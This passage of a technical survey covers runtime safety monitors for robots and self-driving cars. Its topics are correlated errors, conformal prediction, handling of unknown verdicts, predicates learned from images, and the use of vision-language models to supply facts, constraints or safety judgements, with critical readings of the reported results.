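Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose the robot moves fast near the object for one second, and the monitor checks 20 frames, each with a 5% chance that the object is a person. If the monitor treats the frames as independent, it calculates a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, probability that the object is not a person in any of them, and so reports a 64% chance of a violation. But the object is either a person in all 20 frames or a coat stand in all 20, so the correct figure is still 5%.

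Multiplying error rates can also make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose two detectors each miss half of all pedestrians in fog and 0.5% in clear weather, and 1% of driving is in fog. Each then misses about 1% overall. Multiplying gives a 0.01% chance that both miss the same pedestrian. The correct figure is about 0.25%, 25 times higher, because fog affects both detectors at once. Even this figure assumes that their errors are independent within each kind of weather.

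In both examples, the monitor should assign the probability to the shared cause. It can work out the result for a person and for a coat stand, or for fog and for clear weather, and weight each result by that case's probability. An engineer who doesn't know the shared causes can still add the error probabilities to get an upper limit on the chance of at least one error, however the errors are related. For the three tailgating atoms in the previous section, that limit is 15%.

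### Conformal prediction

These calculations also need the probabilities to be right, but a neural network that gives "person" a score of 0.9 may be correct more or less often than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to turn such scores into a decision with a stated error rate. For a network that classifies objects as people, pets or furniture, an engineer who accepts a 5% error rate would proceed as follows:

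1. Collect 99 labelled images that played no part in training the network.
2. Calculate an error score for each image: 1 minus the score that the network gives to the correct class. If it gives "person" 0.7 for an image of a person, the error score is 0.3.
3. Sort the 99 error scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new image, keep every class whose error score would be at most 0.8, which means every class with a network score of at least 0.2.
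5. Turn the remaining classes into a truth value. If only "person" remains, the atom "is a person" is true. If only other classes remain, it is false. If "person" remains along with another class, or if no class remains, it is unknown.

The 95th smallest score is the right cutoff if the new image is exchangeable with the 99 others, which means that every order of the 100 images is equally likely. The new image's error score for its correct class is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. In 95 of these 100 cases, it is no higher than the 95th smallest of the other scores, so the correct class remains. In general, for n examples and an error rate α, the cutoff is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 5% error rate needs at least 19 examples, and a 0.1% error rate needs at least 999.

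The guarantee does not depend on how good the network is, but a poor network leaves more classes in the set, so more atoms are unknown. A set that always contained every class would never be wrong but would be useless, so an evaluation should report how often the result is unknown as well as how often it is wrong.

The 5% is an average over new images and over possible sets of 99 examples. This leaves several things open:

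- **A particular calibration.** One set of 99 examples can be unluckier than another. In about nine cases out of ten, the actual error rate lies between 2% and 9%.
- **Particular kinds of scene.** If 5% of the images show the room at night, the network could be wrong on 43% of those and 3% of the others and still average 5%.
- **Particular classes.** If one object in ten is a person, the method could exclude "person" for half of all people without exceeding 5% overall. Calibrating on 99 images of people instead limits this error to an average of 5% among people.
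- **Successive frames.** At 20 frames a second, a 5% error rate would mean 3,600 wrong frames an hour, and they could all come in a few long stretches.
- **Changed conditions.** If the owner moves the robot to a darker house or replaces its camera, the new images are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Changed conditions are the most serious problem for a safety monitor, because a monitor often matters most in unusual situations. The procedure does not indicate when conditions have changed. The same limits apply when engineers use the procedure to set thresholds for image embeddings or vision-language model answers, which the following sections cover.

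### Responding to an unknown verdict

An unknown verdict still requires a decision about what the vehicle or robot does next. The cost of each option depends on where it happens:

| Response | Robot in a dark hallway | Car on a motorway in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | a few seconds lost | a car behind may hit it |
| Slow down | a slower task | more time to react, but a speed difference to other traffic |
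| Seek more data | a lamp or a second look | little time, at 30 metres a second |
| Continue | it may rush past a child | it may hit something hidden in the fog |

For the robot, slowing down is the best response. As in scene 3, "moves fast" becomes false, so the robot obeys the rule whether or not the object is a person. This works because the robot controls one of the atoms in the rule. A car can't change the colour of a hidden traffic light, but slowing down gives it more time to see the light and shortens its braking distance. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 6 metres from 30 km/h.

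Gathering more data takes time, energy or computing power, and looking at one thing can mean missing another. Ferrando and Malvone limit the resources their monitor can use for this. In their example, distinguishing cuts from rust takes 2 units, distinguishing the kinds of radiation takes 3, and the monitor can use only 3 at a time. It needs both distinctions to establish a violation, so it has to make them one after the other, and it succeeds only if it examines the radiation first. The formula for choosing gave both options the same score, and the researchers' tie-breaking rule happened to select the right one.

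Continuing is reasonable if the gap is likely to last only a few frames or if a violation would do little harm. As a general policy, though, it amounts to treating every unknown result as no violation, which is the problem the third truth value was meant to solve.

A car that stops whenever it cannot classify a nearby object can stop so often that the stops become the main danger. Suppose it passes 200 objects an hour that are close enough for a rule to apply, and it cannot classify 5% of them. It would make ten sudden stops an hour. If one such stop in 10,000 leads to a collision, that is one collision per 1,000 hours. If continuing would lead to an equally serious collision in only one of 100,000 unknown cases, always stopping causes ten times as many collisions as always continuing.

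These rates are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure, especially for rare events. But the comparison shows that an engineer choosing a policy needs to estimate how often the danger is real when the verdict is unknown, and how often the response causes harm. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was also meant to prevent needless stops, and it applied even when the danger was real. A graduated response partly avoids this conflict between preventing needless stops and responding to real danger. The car can start slowing as soon as the verdict becomes unknown, keep gathering sensor data, and pull over only if the uncertainty lasts and there is a safe place to do so.

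## Learning predicate values from images

Fewer safety rules would evaluate to "unknown" if a robot's software could determine the values of more predicates from camera images. An engineer can write "within 10 metres" as a comparison of two numbers, but nobody can write "the robot is pointing a knife at a person" as a formula over pixels. One proposal is for people to keep writing the rules while a trained network determines whether each atomic predicate is true.

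In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) present NEUPRO, a system for robots that learns predicate values from images. They assume that experts write the rules, because the responsible institution should decide what counts as safe.

### Labelling atoms or labelling rules

A network learns predicates from labelled examples. For the rule "a scene is unsafe if the robot holds a sharp object and that object is close to a person", an annotator can label every atom in an image, such as holds(robot, scissors) and close(scissors, person), or record only whether the scene is unsafe.

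Labelling every atom can take far more labels than labelling only the outcome of each rule. An image with six objects has 30 ordered pairs, so eight predicates about pairs give 240 atoms per image, or 240,000 labels for 1,000 images. Labelling the outcomes of ten rules for the same images takes 10,000 labels.

But a rule label contains less information. An "unsafe" label means that both atoms are true, while a "safe" label leaves three possibilities: the robot holds the scissors far from anyone, the scissors lie next to a person, or neither atom is true. If the image shows several sharp objects, even an "unsafe" label doesn't identify which one is the problem.

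A network can also satisfy every rule while assigning the wrong values to the atoms. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025). In their example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that learns only from "stop" and "go" labels may set redLight to true for both red lights and pedestrians. Its decisions are all correct, so testing them can't reveal the error.

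The error matters once the rules change. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes an ambulance that reuses the learned predicates with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. If somebody steps into the road, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. A monitor has the same weakness, because engineers keep adding exceptions to its rules. It would also give the wrong reason for its alarms, and an engineer would look for a red light when the cause was a pedestrian.

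The confusion arises because the rule treats the two predicates alike, but gaps in the training images can cause similar confusion. Suppose every training image with scissors near a person also shows the robot holding them. The network could then set holds(robot, scissors) to true in every image and still make no mistakes on the rule.

A compromise is to label the atoms in only some of the data. One version of *Logi-PAR* (2026), a system that recognises patients' activities, has atom labels for a small part of the data and only activity labels for the rest. It trains the perception network first, so that the atoms have stable meanings before training adjusts the rules. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) train a network to satisfy the rules while comparing each input with a handful of labelled examples. They report significant improvements in learning the intended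 predicates, including on real driving images.

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to estimate each atom's robustness from images, meaning the margin by which the atom holds or fails. Rules combine these margins by taking minimums and maximums, which never increase the largest error. If no atom's margin is off by more than half a metre, no rule's margin is either. One calibration therefore covers every rule built from these atoms in this way, including rules written later. Training on rule labels gives no such assurance for a new rule.

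### How NEUPRO reaches a verdict

NEUPRO processes an image in five steps:

1. Grounding DINO, a pretrained detector that finds objects named in words, locates the objects and describes each one by a list of numbers, its features.
2. A small network takes the features of the objects in an atom and outputs a soft truth value, a number between 0 and 1. For example, holds(robot, scissors) might get 0.9.
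3. "Not" turns a value x into 1 − x.
4. "And" multiplies the values. If close(scissors, person) has the value 0.8, the two conditions together get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
5. "Or" combines all instantiations of the same rule, such as one for the scissors and one for a knife, with a smoothed maximum: γ log(exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ)).

Multiplying condition values penalises long rules. If a rule has seven conditions, each with the value 0.9, their product is 0.48, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would treat the combination as false although each condition is very likely true.

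The number γ in the last step controls the smoothing. When γ is close to 0, the result is almost the ordinary maximum. The table shows the effect of larger values.

| Values of the instantiations | Maximum | Smoothed, γ = 0.01 | Smoothed, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at 0.9, nine at 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ten at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| ten at 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| ten at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.13 |

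With γ = 0.1, ten doubtful objects produce about the same value as one object that probably breaks the rule. A robot at a crowded workbench could therefore raise an alarm even though no single object justifies one. The value in the last row is above 1, so it can't be a probability, and an implementation has to limit or rescale it. A small γ avoids both problems but makes training less informative.

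Training compares the final value with the rule label and passes the error back through the same formulas to the small network. Suppose the scissors scene gets 0.72, but its label is "safe". Lowering the value for "holds" by 0.1 would reduce the product by 0.08, and lowering "close" by the same amount would reduce it by 0.09. Training therefore lowers both, even if only one was wrong. Only other images can separate the two predicates, such as one with scissors lying unheld beside a person.

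The smoothed maximum distributes the correction among the objects. If one instantiation has the value 0.9 and nine have 0.5, the first receives 86% of the correction at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.01, the first receives practically all of it, so the network learns almost nothing about the other nine from that image.

### Results on real robot images

Ye and colleagues collected REASON, a dataset of images of a real robot in seven tasks. Its labels cover atoms as well as rules, so they could test whether the learned predicates were right. The next table shows how often each method judged a scene correctly. The black-box classifiers are networks, one per task, that output only "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen3.5 9B is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a text question as input.

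| Task | NEUPRO | Separate black-box classifiers | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Cabinet | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Near | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Above | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Collision | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Close | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Pointing | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| All tasks together | 0.92 | not tested | 0.55 |

A second VLM, DeepSeek-VL2, scored 0.44 across all tasks, or 0.48 when the prompt included the rules. Including the rules did not improve Qwen's overall score.

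NEUPRO scores much higher than the two VLMs, but those are small models that had no training on these images. The black-box classifiers did have that training, so they are a harder test. They come within 0.04 of NEUPRO on four of the seven tasks, and their unweighted average is 0.91, about the same as NEUPRO's score on all tasks together, so the evidence that NEUPRO is more accurate is modest. Its clearer advantages are that one model handles all seven tasks and that it can list the atoms behind an alarm, for example that the robot is holding scissors and that the scissors are close to a person.

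Such an explanation is useful only if the atoms are right. Ye and colleagues tested eight predicates, and NEUPRO was more accurate than both VLMs on all of them, but they used only five test images per predicate. Even a predicate that was correct on all five could have a true error rate as high as 45% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The transfer tests offer some further evidence against reasoning shortcuts, because the predicates' accuracy stayed high with objects and tasks that were not in their training data.

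Another test used pairs of scenes that differ in only one respect. Holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe, while holding a towel there is safe. Similarly, holding a sharp object near a person is unsafe, while holding a blunt one is safe. NEUPRO was right every time. Qwen was right about 96% of the towel scenes and none of the cup scenes, so it answered "safe" almost regardless of the object. The comparison somewhat favors NEUPRO, which also uses background knowledge about which objects are hard or sharp and so doesn't have to determine this from the image. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss a violation if this knowledge lacks an object's properties.

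NEUPRO also depends on the detector. If Grounding DINO misses the scissors, there is no atom about them, not even one with an uncertain value, so the scene may look safe. NEUPRO judges single images from one camera, so it can't use an earlier frame that showed the scissors or tell whether a cup is sliding towards the table edge.

The evidence for NEUPRO's efficiency is stronger. NEUPRO builds a graph of only the rule instantiations that are active in the current images, whereas an alternative version stores the rules and atoms in large arrays that use a lot of memory. With 102 rules, the graph version trained 9.1 times faster than the array version and reduced peak memory by a factor of 14.3, at the same accuracy. The speed of verdicts, which matters most to a running monitor, improved by a factor of only 1.6.

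### Reference images instead of named predicates

The logic in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* uses reference images instead of detectors for named objects and relations. An engineer supplies images of a situation, and the monitor measures how similar the current image is to them.

A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for similar images. A predicate consists of the embeddings of one or more reference images, a way to measure distance, a way to combine the distances if there are several references, and a threshold. If the distances are combined by taking their minimum, the predicate is true when the current image is within the threshold of at least one reference. Temporal operators such as "always" and "until" apply to these predicates as usual.

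In the paper's example, the reference images show an object the robot has not grasped, and the rule requires every frame to resemble them, with a threshold of 0.409.

| Frame | Distance to the nearest reference image | Threshold minus distance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

The robot grasps the object in frame 15, and the monitor reports a violation. The robustness of the whole trace is therefore −0.018. (The paper prints −0.019, probably because it calculated with unrounded distances.)

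The threshold has no natural value, so it is set using recordings with a correct label for every frame. One method tries each observed distance as the threshold and keeps the one with the highest F1. The other applies conformal prediction to whole recordings. Each recording's score is the largest distance among the frames in which the predicate is true, because a lower threshold would miss at least one of them. With an accepted error rate of 10%, the monitor should detect every such frame in at least 90% of new recordings from the same source.

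This guarantee prevents missed violations only if the reference images show the unsafe state, and in the example they show the safe one. Raising the threshold to 0.43 would make the monitor better at recognising ungrasped objects, but all four frames would then satisfy the rule, and the monitor would miss the grasp. To be cautious about such a rule, an engineer has to calibrate in the opposite direction.

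### Agreement with ground truth

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car, whose exact position gives the correct answer. In the table, precision is the share of reported frames that are genuine, and recall is the share of genuine frames that the monitor reports.

| Predicate | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | best F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98.6% |
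| At the goal | conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 | 98.5% |
| Near the obstacle | best F1 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 96.5% |
| Near the obstacle | conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 | 96.5% |

The agreement figures overstate how well the monitor performs because both predicates are rarely true. The precision and recall imply that the car is at the goal in about 5% of frames and near the obstacle in about 7%. A monitor that always output "false" would therefore be correct in about 95% of frames for the goal and 93% for the obstacle. The obstacle precision is more informative, because it shows that about three in ten of the frames the monitor reports as near the obstacle are false alarms, even in a simple simulated world.

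In a simulated task with a robot arm, agreement was 97.3% for grasping an object and 91.4% for placing it, and the monitor got the order of the two right in all 24 test runs. The monitor's F1 averaged 0.82 over three simulated manipulation tasks, slightly above the 0.79 of the best competing method, but was only 0.59 on the hardest task, sorting blocks by colour.

The researchers also used recordings of real robots from DROID, a public dataset. On five recordings with several phases each, average agreement was 94.0%, and the order of the phases was right in four. A further test on 15 recordings produced a much worse result. The predicate "the gripper has released the object" had a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.162, and agreed with the truth in only 16.3% of frames. These figures imply that the system marked the predicate true in almost every frame. The researchers explain that an open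 gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go.

The monitor still got the order "hold, then release" right in all 15 recordings. But the researchers had selected recordings that contain this sequence, and a release predicate that is nearly always true satisfies the second half as soon as the monitor detects a hold. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would detect a robot's failure to let go.

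### What a reference image leaves undefined

A lawyer can object to a threshold of 10 metres in a tailgating rule and an engineer can measure it, even if it is badly chosen. A threshold of 0.409 has no unit, which makes it harder to dispute or measure. A photograph of a robot near an obstacle also shows a particular floor, lamp and camera angle, and the predicate does not state which of these matter. If the robot moves to a room with a darker floor, the distance that the predicate compares with its threshold may grow even though the obstacle is just as near.

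Alarms also become harder to interpret. NEUPRO can report that the scissors are close to a person, while an embedding monitor can report only that the image was 0.427 away from a reference. The researchers list limited interpretability as one of the embedding method's two main weaknesses. The other is that the method works only where the network represents the relevant situations differently. For the DROID tests, they used a network trained on DROID's own videos because it separated these situations better than a general-purpose one. Replacing the network changes every distance, so an engineer would have to recalibrate every threshold.

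The logic also cannot instantiate a rule for each entity, because it compares whole images and has no variables for entities. It therefore suits rules about the general state of a task better than rules about particular road users.

Learning predicates from images lets engineers describe things that their vocabulary has no word for. A few pictures of a fallen mattress might be enough to define a predicate, without a new category in the detector. But someone still has to define the situation to label the calibration frames. In the car experiment, "near the obstacle" means within 0.5 units of a given point, and in the DROID experiment, "hold" means a gripper reading above 0.5. These definitions are used to label the frames instead of being written in the monitor, so they are easier to overlook.

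### Rules about quantities the car cannot measure

A simulator can supply such labels automatically. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, start with a rule that uses exact facts about the world and look for a substitute that uses only what the car can observe.

In one of their two scenarios, ego follows a black car and must stay between 5 and 15 metres from it. The simulator has the true distance, but the monitor receives only data such as the number of black pixels in the camera image. The researchers proceed as follows:

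1. They simulate 2,000 drives and use the true distance to label each one as safe or unsafe.
2. They remove the last 100 simulation steps from the observable data of each drive, so that the monitor has to predict the outcome.
3. A search program generates formulas in signal temporal logic, changes them at random, and keeps those that best separate safe from unsafe drives.
4. They repeat the search on ten batches of 200 drives and add up the robustness of the ten resulting formulas. A negative total means a predicted violation.

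On 400 new drives in the first scenario, the combined monitor predicted 53 of 69 violations on average, with roughly three false alarms. Its F1 score was 0.84 there and 0.83 in the second scenario, where ego has to avoid traffic cones. Two older methods labelled every drive in the first scenario as safe. Because unsafe drives were rare, they were right 83% of the time, but they found no violations. Nesterini and colleagues avoided this with a large penalty for any formula that misclassifies more than 70% of either the safe or the unsafe drives.

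The formulas are readable, unlike an embedding distance. One requires that, at some point after step 321, the number of black pixels falls below 38 and stays there. The researchers interpret this as not getting too close to a black object, such as the dark box that sometimes misleads ego's steering. Another formula contains an impossible condition, that the number of orange pixels is less than zero. After simplification, this formula requires the second-largest box around a detected object to be big enough near the end of the drive, probably because the car would otherwise not have recognised all the cones in time.

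Because these formulas are readable, their limits are also easy to see. A count of black pixels is a plausible warning sign in a simulation with a black car and a dark box, but on a real road it would also respond to shadows, tyres and nightfall. The experiments assumed noise-free sensors. Finding the ten formulas took 16 hours for the first scenario, but this happens before the drive, so it doesn't slow the monitor.

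### Predicates from a robot's own attempts

In all these methods, people choose what the predicates should mean, or at least which measurements a formula may use. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) instead lets a robot's software invent new predicates from its own successes and failures.

The predicates are short Python programs that can use the robot's measurements and query a VLM about the image. For example, the program for "the robot holds the block" first checks the gripper. If the fingers are open, it returns "false". Otherwise, it crops the image to the robot and the block and queries the VLM about whether the robot is holding the block. Other predicates, such as "this block is on the plate, or on something that is on the plate", are built from existing ones.

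The robot makes a plan with its current predicates and carries it out. If an action fails, the software shows a vision-language model examples of success and failure and asks it for a program that distinguishes them. A search then selects the predicates that best predict when actions work, favoring small sets. This way, a simulated robot can learn that a coffee machine works only if the jug is inside it. A version without image queries could not reliably determine this from object positions.

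In five simulated environments, the robot practised on 5 to 20 tasks and then solved nearly all of the harder test tasks, about as many as it solved with hand-designed predicates. People still supplied the basic skills, object types and features such as positions. *ExoPredicator* (2025), which follows the same general approach, simplifies the perception problem to focus on how the environment changes.

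These predicates serve planning, and a safety monitor needs different ones. Whether a person is nearby does not affect whether the robot picks up scissors successfully, so the search would probably discard "close to a person". The software could learn that this predicate matters only if injuries counted as failures, and the robot would then have to cause some injuries, at least in simulation. People therefore still have to decide which predicates matter for safety, even if a program can write them.

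### Where the engineering effort goes

The results above largely support the objection that learning predicates only shifts engineers' work from writing definitions to collecting images, labelling them, and checking the resulting predicates. NEUPRO needs rules, background knowledge and labels, the embedding monitor needs reference images and labelled recordings, and Nesterini and colleagues need a simulator that resembles the road.

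Rule labels reduce the work of training but not of validation. Because of reasoning shortcuts, engineers have to test the atoms themselves, which requires atom labels. To show with 95% confidence that a predicate is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, they need 299 independent test images without a single error. Eight predicates would need about 2,400 images, compared with the 40 in the NEUPRO study. Showing an error rate below 0.1% would take about 24,000, and even a rate of 0.1% produced 72 wrong frames an hour in the earlier example. Engineers may have to repeat much of this testing when they change the camera or detector.

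On the other hand, people may be easier to find for the remaining work, because labelling images takes less specialist training than writing formulas. These studies report accuracy and computing time but not working hours, so they don't show whether learning takes less human work overall.

Whether a predicate should be learned from images probably depends on the predicate. A car with a good distance measurement gains little from a learned predicate for "too close to the van", and it would lose a definition that people can inspect. No usable formula exists for "pointing a knife at a person", so without a learned predicate, a monitor may be unable to check the rule at all.

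## Vision-language models as a source of facts and constraints

A network that learns to recognise "pointing a knife at a person" needs labelled images of people, knives and robots. A vision-language model (VLM) can attempt the same task without those labelled images, because an engineer can phrase the predicate as a question about the camera image. Engineers have also given VLMs broader tasks, such as working out what a robot should avoid in a corridor. The table lists four kinds of task and the parts of the monitor that stay symbolic in each.

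| Task for the VLM | Example of its output | What stays symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Determine whether an atom is true | the school bus's stop arm is out | the rules, their instantiation and the checking over time |
| Propose constraints | avoid the area around the wet floor sign | the vocabulary for constraints and the program that enforces them |
| Set a rule's parameters | the road is snowy | the rule's formula and the table that turns labels into numbers |
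| Judge safety directly | this trajectory is unsafe | only the alarm and the response to it |

*Vision and Language* (2026) describes three driving systems that use vision-language models. It concludes that the models' output works best as a statement of risk, intent or constraints, and less well as input for calculating a trajectory.

### Questions about single atoms

Most monitors for driving rules need exact spatial relations, which only a simulator can supply. Because of this limitation, *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models* (Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses VLMs to connect the rules with a car's camera images.

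Ramdhan and colleagues tested VLM answers on real recordings, which they analysed afterwards rather than in a moving car. They put questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model from 2025, and stored the answers in the scene graphs. For weather and road surface, they used one image per recording. Compared with human labels, the answers had an F1 of 0.94 for weather and 0.98 for road surface.

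The stop arm of a school bus was harder to identify correctly. No school bus in their dataset extends its arm, so they added seven dashcam videos of buses with the arm extended. The model detected the arm in all seven, but it also reported an extended arm in seven recordings without one, so half of its positive results were wrong. The dataset's reference data list only 54 school bus appearances, so the error rate among recordings with a bus is roughly one in eight or higher.

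The timing was also unreliable. The scene graphs showed a bus with its arm out for only 62% of the time that the arm was out, partly because the detector repeatedly lost track of the bus. A monitor checking the rule "ego stays stopped until the arm is in" would treat each gap as a retraction and permit ego to drive on.

Using a VLM to supply facts about the scene changes the monitor less than other uses do. People still write the rule, and once the VLM's answer is in the scene graph, the check gives the same result every time. An engineer investigating a false alarm can compare the stored entry "stop arm extended" with the image.

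### Constraints that a robot works out on the spot

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe CORE, a system for mobile robots in places that nobody has mapped or written rules for. It works in four steps:

1. A VLM receives the camera image, general guidelines such as "follow pedestrian social norms", and the definitions of four operators: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. It outputs a short justification and two lists of predicates, one for places where the robot may go and one for places it must avoid. In an office, these could be ON(floor) and AROUND(wet_floor_sign).
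2. A segmentation network finds the named things in the image. ON and NEAR select only the pixels of the thing itself, AROUND adds a border, and BETWEEN fills the space between things, such as a row of traffic cones.
3. A depth camera places these pixels on a floor map with squares of 20 by 20 centimetres. A square is safe if at least half of the observations of it are safe.
4. The controller changes the robot's planned movement as little as possible while keeping it in the safe area. It limits the speed towards the boundary to a quarter of the remaining distance per second, so the robot may approach at 0.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.1 from 40 centimetres.

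Each of these predicates describes a region, whereas tooClose(ego, van1) is either true or false. The only rule is to stay in the permitted area. The names can mislead, since NEAR(wet_floor_sign) covers only the sign and AROUND(wet_floor_sign) covers the floor next to it.

The counting in step 3 reduces the effect of single errors, but it makes the map slow to change. If the robot has 20 safe observations of a square and a cleaner then puts up a sign beside it, the square stays marked as safe until the robot has more than 20 unsafe ones.

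The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In half of the 60 trials, the robot's normal controller steered it toward a place it should avoid, such as the area behind a line of cones. In the other half, the planned route was harmless, and CORE had to let the robot complete it.

| Source of the constraints | Harmless routes completed (of 30) | Unsafe routes prevented (of 30) |
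|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 30 | 29 |
| CORE | 29 | 28 |
| Rules that a language model wrote without seeing the place | 28 | 5 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 | 0 |

There were only 12 different tasks, each repeated five times, so the sample is less varied than the totals suggest. On a real Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 harmless trials and 13 of 15 unsafe ones. Most of the failures came from misplacing a constraint or misdetecting an object.

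The VLM did worse on single images than these results suggest. Gemma 3 27B, the model used in the trials, predicted the safe regions correctly in 91% of 100 images and the unsafe ones in 85%. In the simulated trials, the robot usually had several chances to recognise a hazard before reaching it. In the failures the researchers attribute to the VLM, it identified the hazard too late.

Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that the robot stays safe on at least 90% of its journeys. They use the detection rate from the same 100 images, which came from their own experimental set-up, and assume that the system identifies each hazard before the robot enters it. The simulation is too small to confirm the figure, because two failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate between about 1% and 22%.

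The CORE paper contrasts its method with earlier ones in which a person supplies the safety rules or describes the scene. Examples are the navigation system of Feng and colleagues, in which a user gives the robot instructions, and the method in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* by Brunke and colleagues (2025), for robots that handle objects. CORE needs no such input about the place, but the experiment does not show that it is safer than these methods. The third row of the table is meant to resemble rules fixed in advance, but those rules came from a language model that had never received an image of the building. A person who knows the building would probably write much better ones. When the rules were correct, supplying them in advance worked slightly better than CORE.

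CORE's constraints are readable, so an engineer can see afterwards that AROUND(wet_floor_sign) was missing, but nothing reveals the omission during the run. Someone can review written rules before the robot starts, but can't do the same for CORE's constraints because they depend on what the VLM identifies in each image.

### Labels that set the numbers in a rule

The VLM has much less freedom in the third task. A fixed following distance doesn't account for the condition of the road. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to supply this information for a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle.

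The VLM classifies each camera image by road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. A fixed table then assigns the road surface a friction coefficient, which limits how hard the car can brake and steer. Multiplying the coefficient by gravitational acceleration gives the car's maximum braking deceleration.

| Road surface | Friction coefficient | Strongest braking | Braking distance at 50 km/h |
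|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 7.8 m/s² | 12 m |
| Wet | 0.4 | 3.9 m/s² | 25 m |
| Snow | 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 49 m |

The required gap to the vehicle ahead includes this braking distance. Poor visibility adds a margin that grows with speed. Braking and steering share the available grip, so a car that brakes hard in a snowy bend has less left for steering. The controller therefore slows down before the bend.

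An engineer can review the limits for all 54 combinations of labels. A wrong label can't remove the rule or add a new one, but it can select the wrong limits, which can be dangerous. If the VLM classifies snow as dry road, the formula allows 12 metres for braking when the car needs 49.

Yang and colleagues tested VLM-CASE in CARLA. In the hardest test, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop on a dry road, on a wet road in heavy rain at night, or on snow. The car with VLM-CASE completed all 54 runs. With the same controller but limits permanently set for a dry road in clear weather, the car completed 44 runs, including only half of those on snow. In a separate test on snow without a vehicle ahead, the car completed all 18 runs with VLM-CASE and six with the fixed limits.

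These results depend on fine-tuning. The VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, got all four labels right in only 42.5% of images before fine-tuning and in 98.3% after training on 8,448 labelled images. But the training and test images came from the same simulator, in which snow is a texture laid over the road. Real roads can also have clear ice or gravel, and neither has a label. The comparison also doesn't show that the task needs a VLM, because an ordinary image classifier trained on the same images might do just as well.

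### Direct judgements of a planned trajectory

A VLM can also replace the rules entirely. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang et al., 2026) draws the car's planned trajectory onto the front camera image and prompts a VLM to classify the trajectory as safe or unsafe. A trajectory is unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision.

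The VLMs' written answers missed most of the unsafe trajectories. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged only 4.6% of them, and Cosmos-Reason2-8B flagged 39.1%. The method therefore ignores the written answer and uses the VLM's internal representation of the image and prompt. A simple classifier estimates the probability of a collision from this representation. Conformal prediction then sets separate thresholds for safe and unsafe trajectories, giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble the current image.

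The aim is to flag at least 90% of unsafe trajectories on average. On 15,321 images from simulated scenarios that were not used for calibration, the monitor came close:

| | Unsafe trajectories flagged | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, direct answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, direct answer | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

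A monitor that flags about half of all safe trajectories raises too many false alarms to control the brakes. Only about a quarter of either model's alarms were correct, even though about one in six test trajectories was unsafe. If one trajectory in 1,000 were unsafe, which is probably still far more than in ordinary driving, only about one in 580 of Qwen's alarms would be correct.

The monitor could rule out neither "safe" nor "unsafe" in 37.6% of cases with Qwen and 33.6% with Cosmos. Marques and colleagues count these cases as alarms but suggest that they could trigger a different response, much like the unknown verdicts discussed earlier.

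The guarantee requires new images to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not hold in their experiment. A version that used the same thresholds for all images flagged 77.5% of unsafe trajectories with Qwen, well below the target. Giving more weight to calibration examples similar to the new image raised the rate to the target, but the results are sensitive to the settings that define similarity.

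The monitor also covers only collisions. It would label a car "safe" if the car passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. When the monitor raises an alarm, it doesn't identify a rule or an object, so an engineer has little information to act on. *SafeVL*, which also uses a VLM to detect trajectories that could lead to a crash, identifies two obstacles to such work: unsafe driving data are scarce, and VLMs do not link their judgements closely enough to particular objects in the image.

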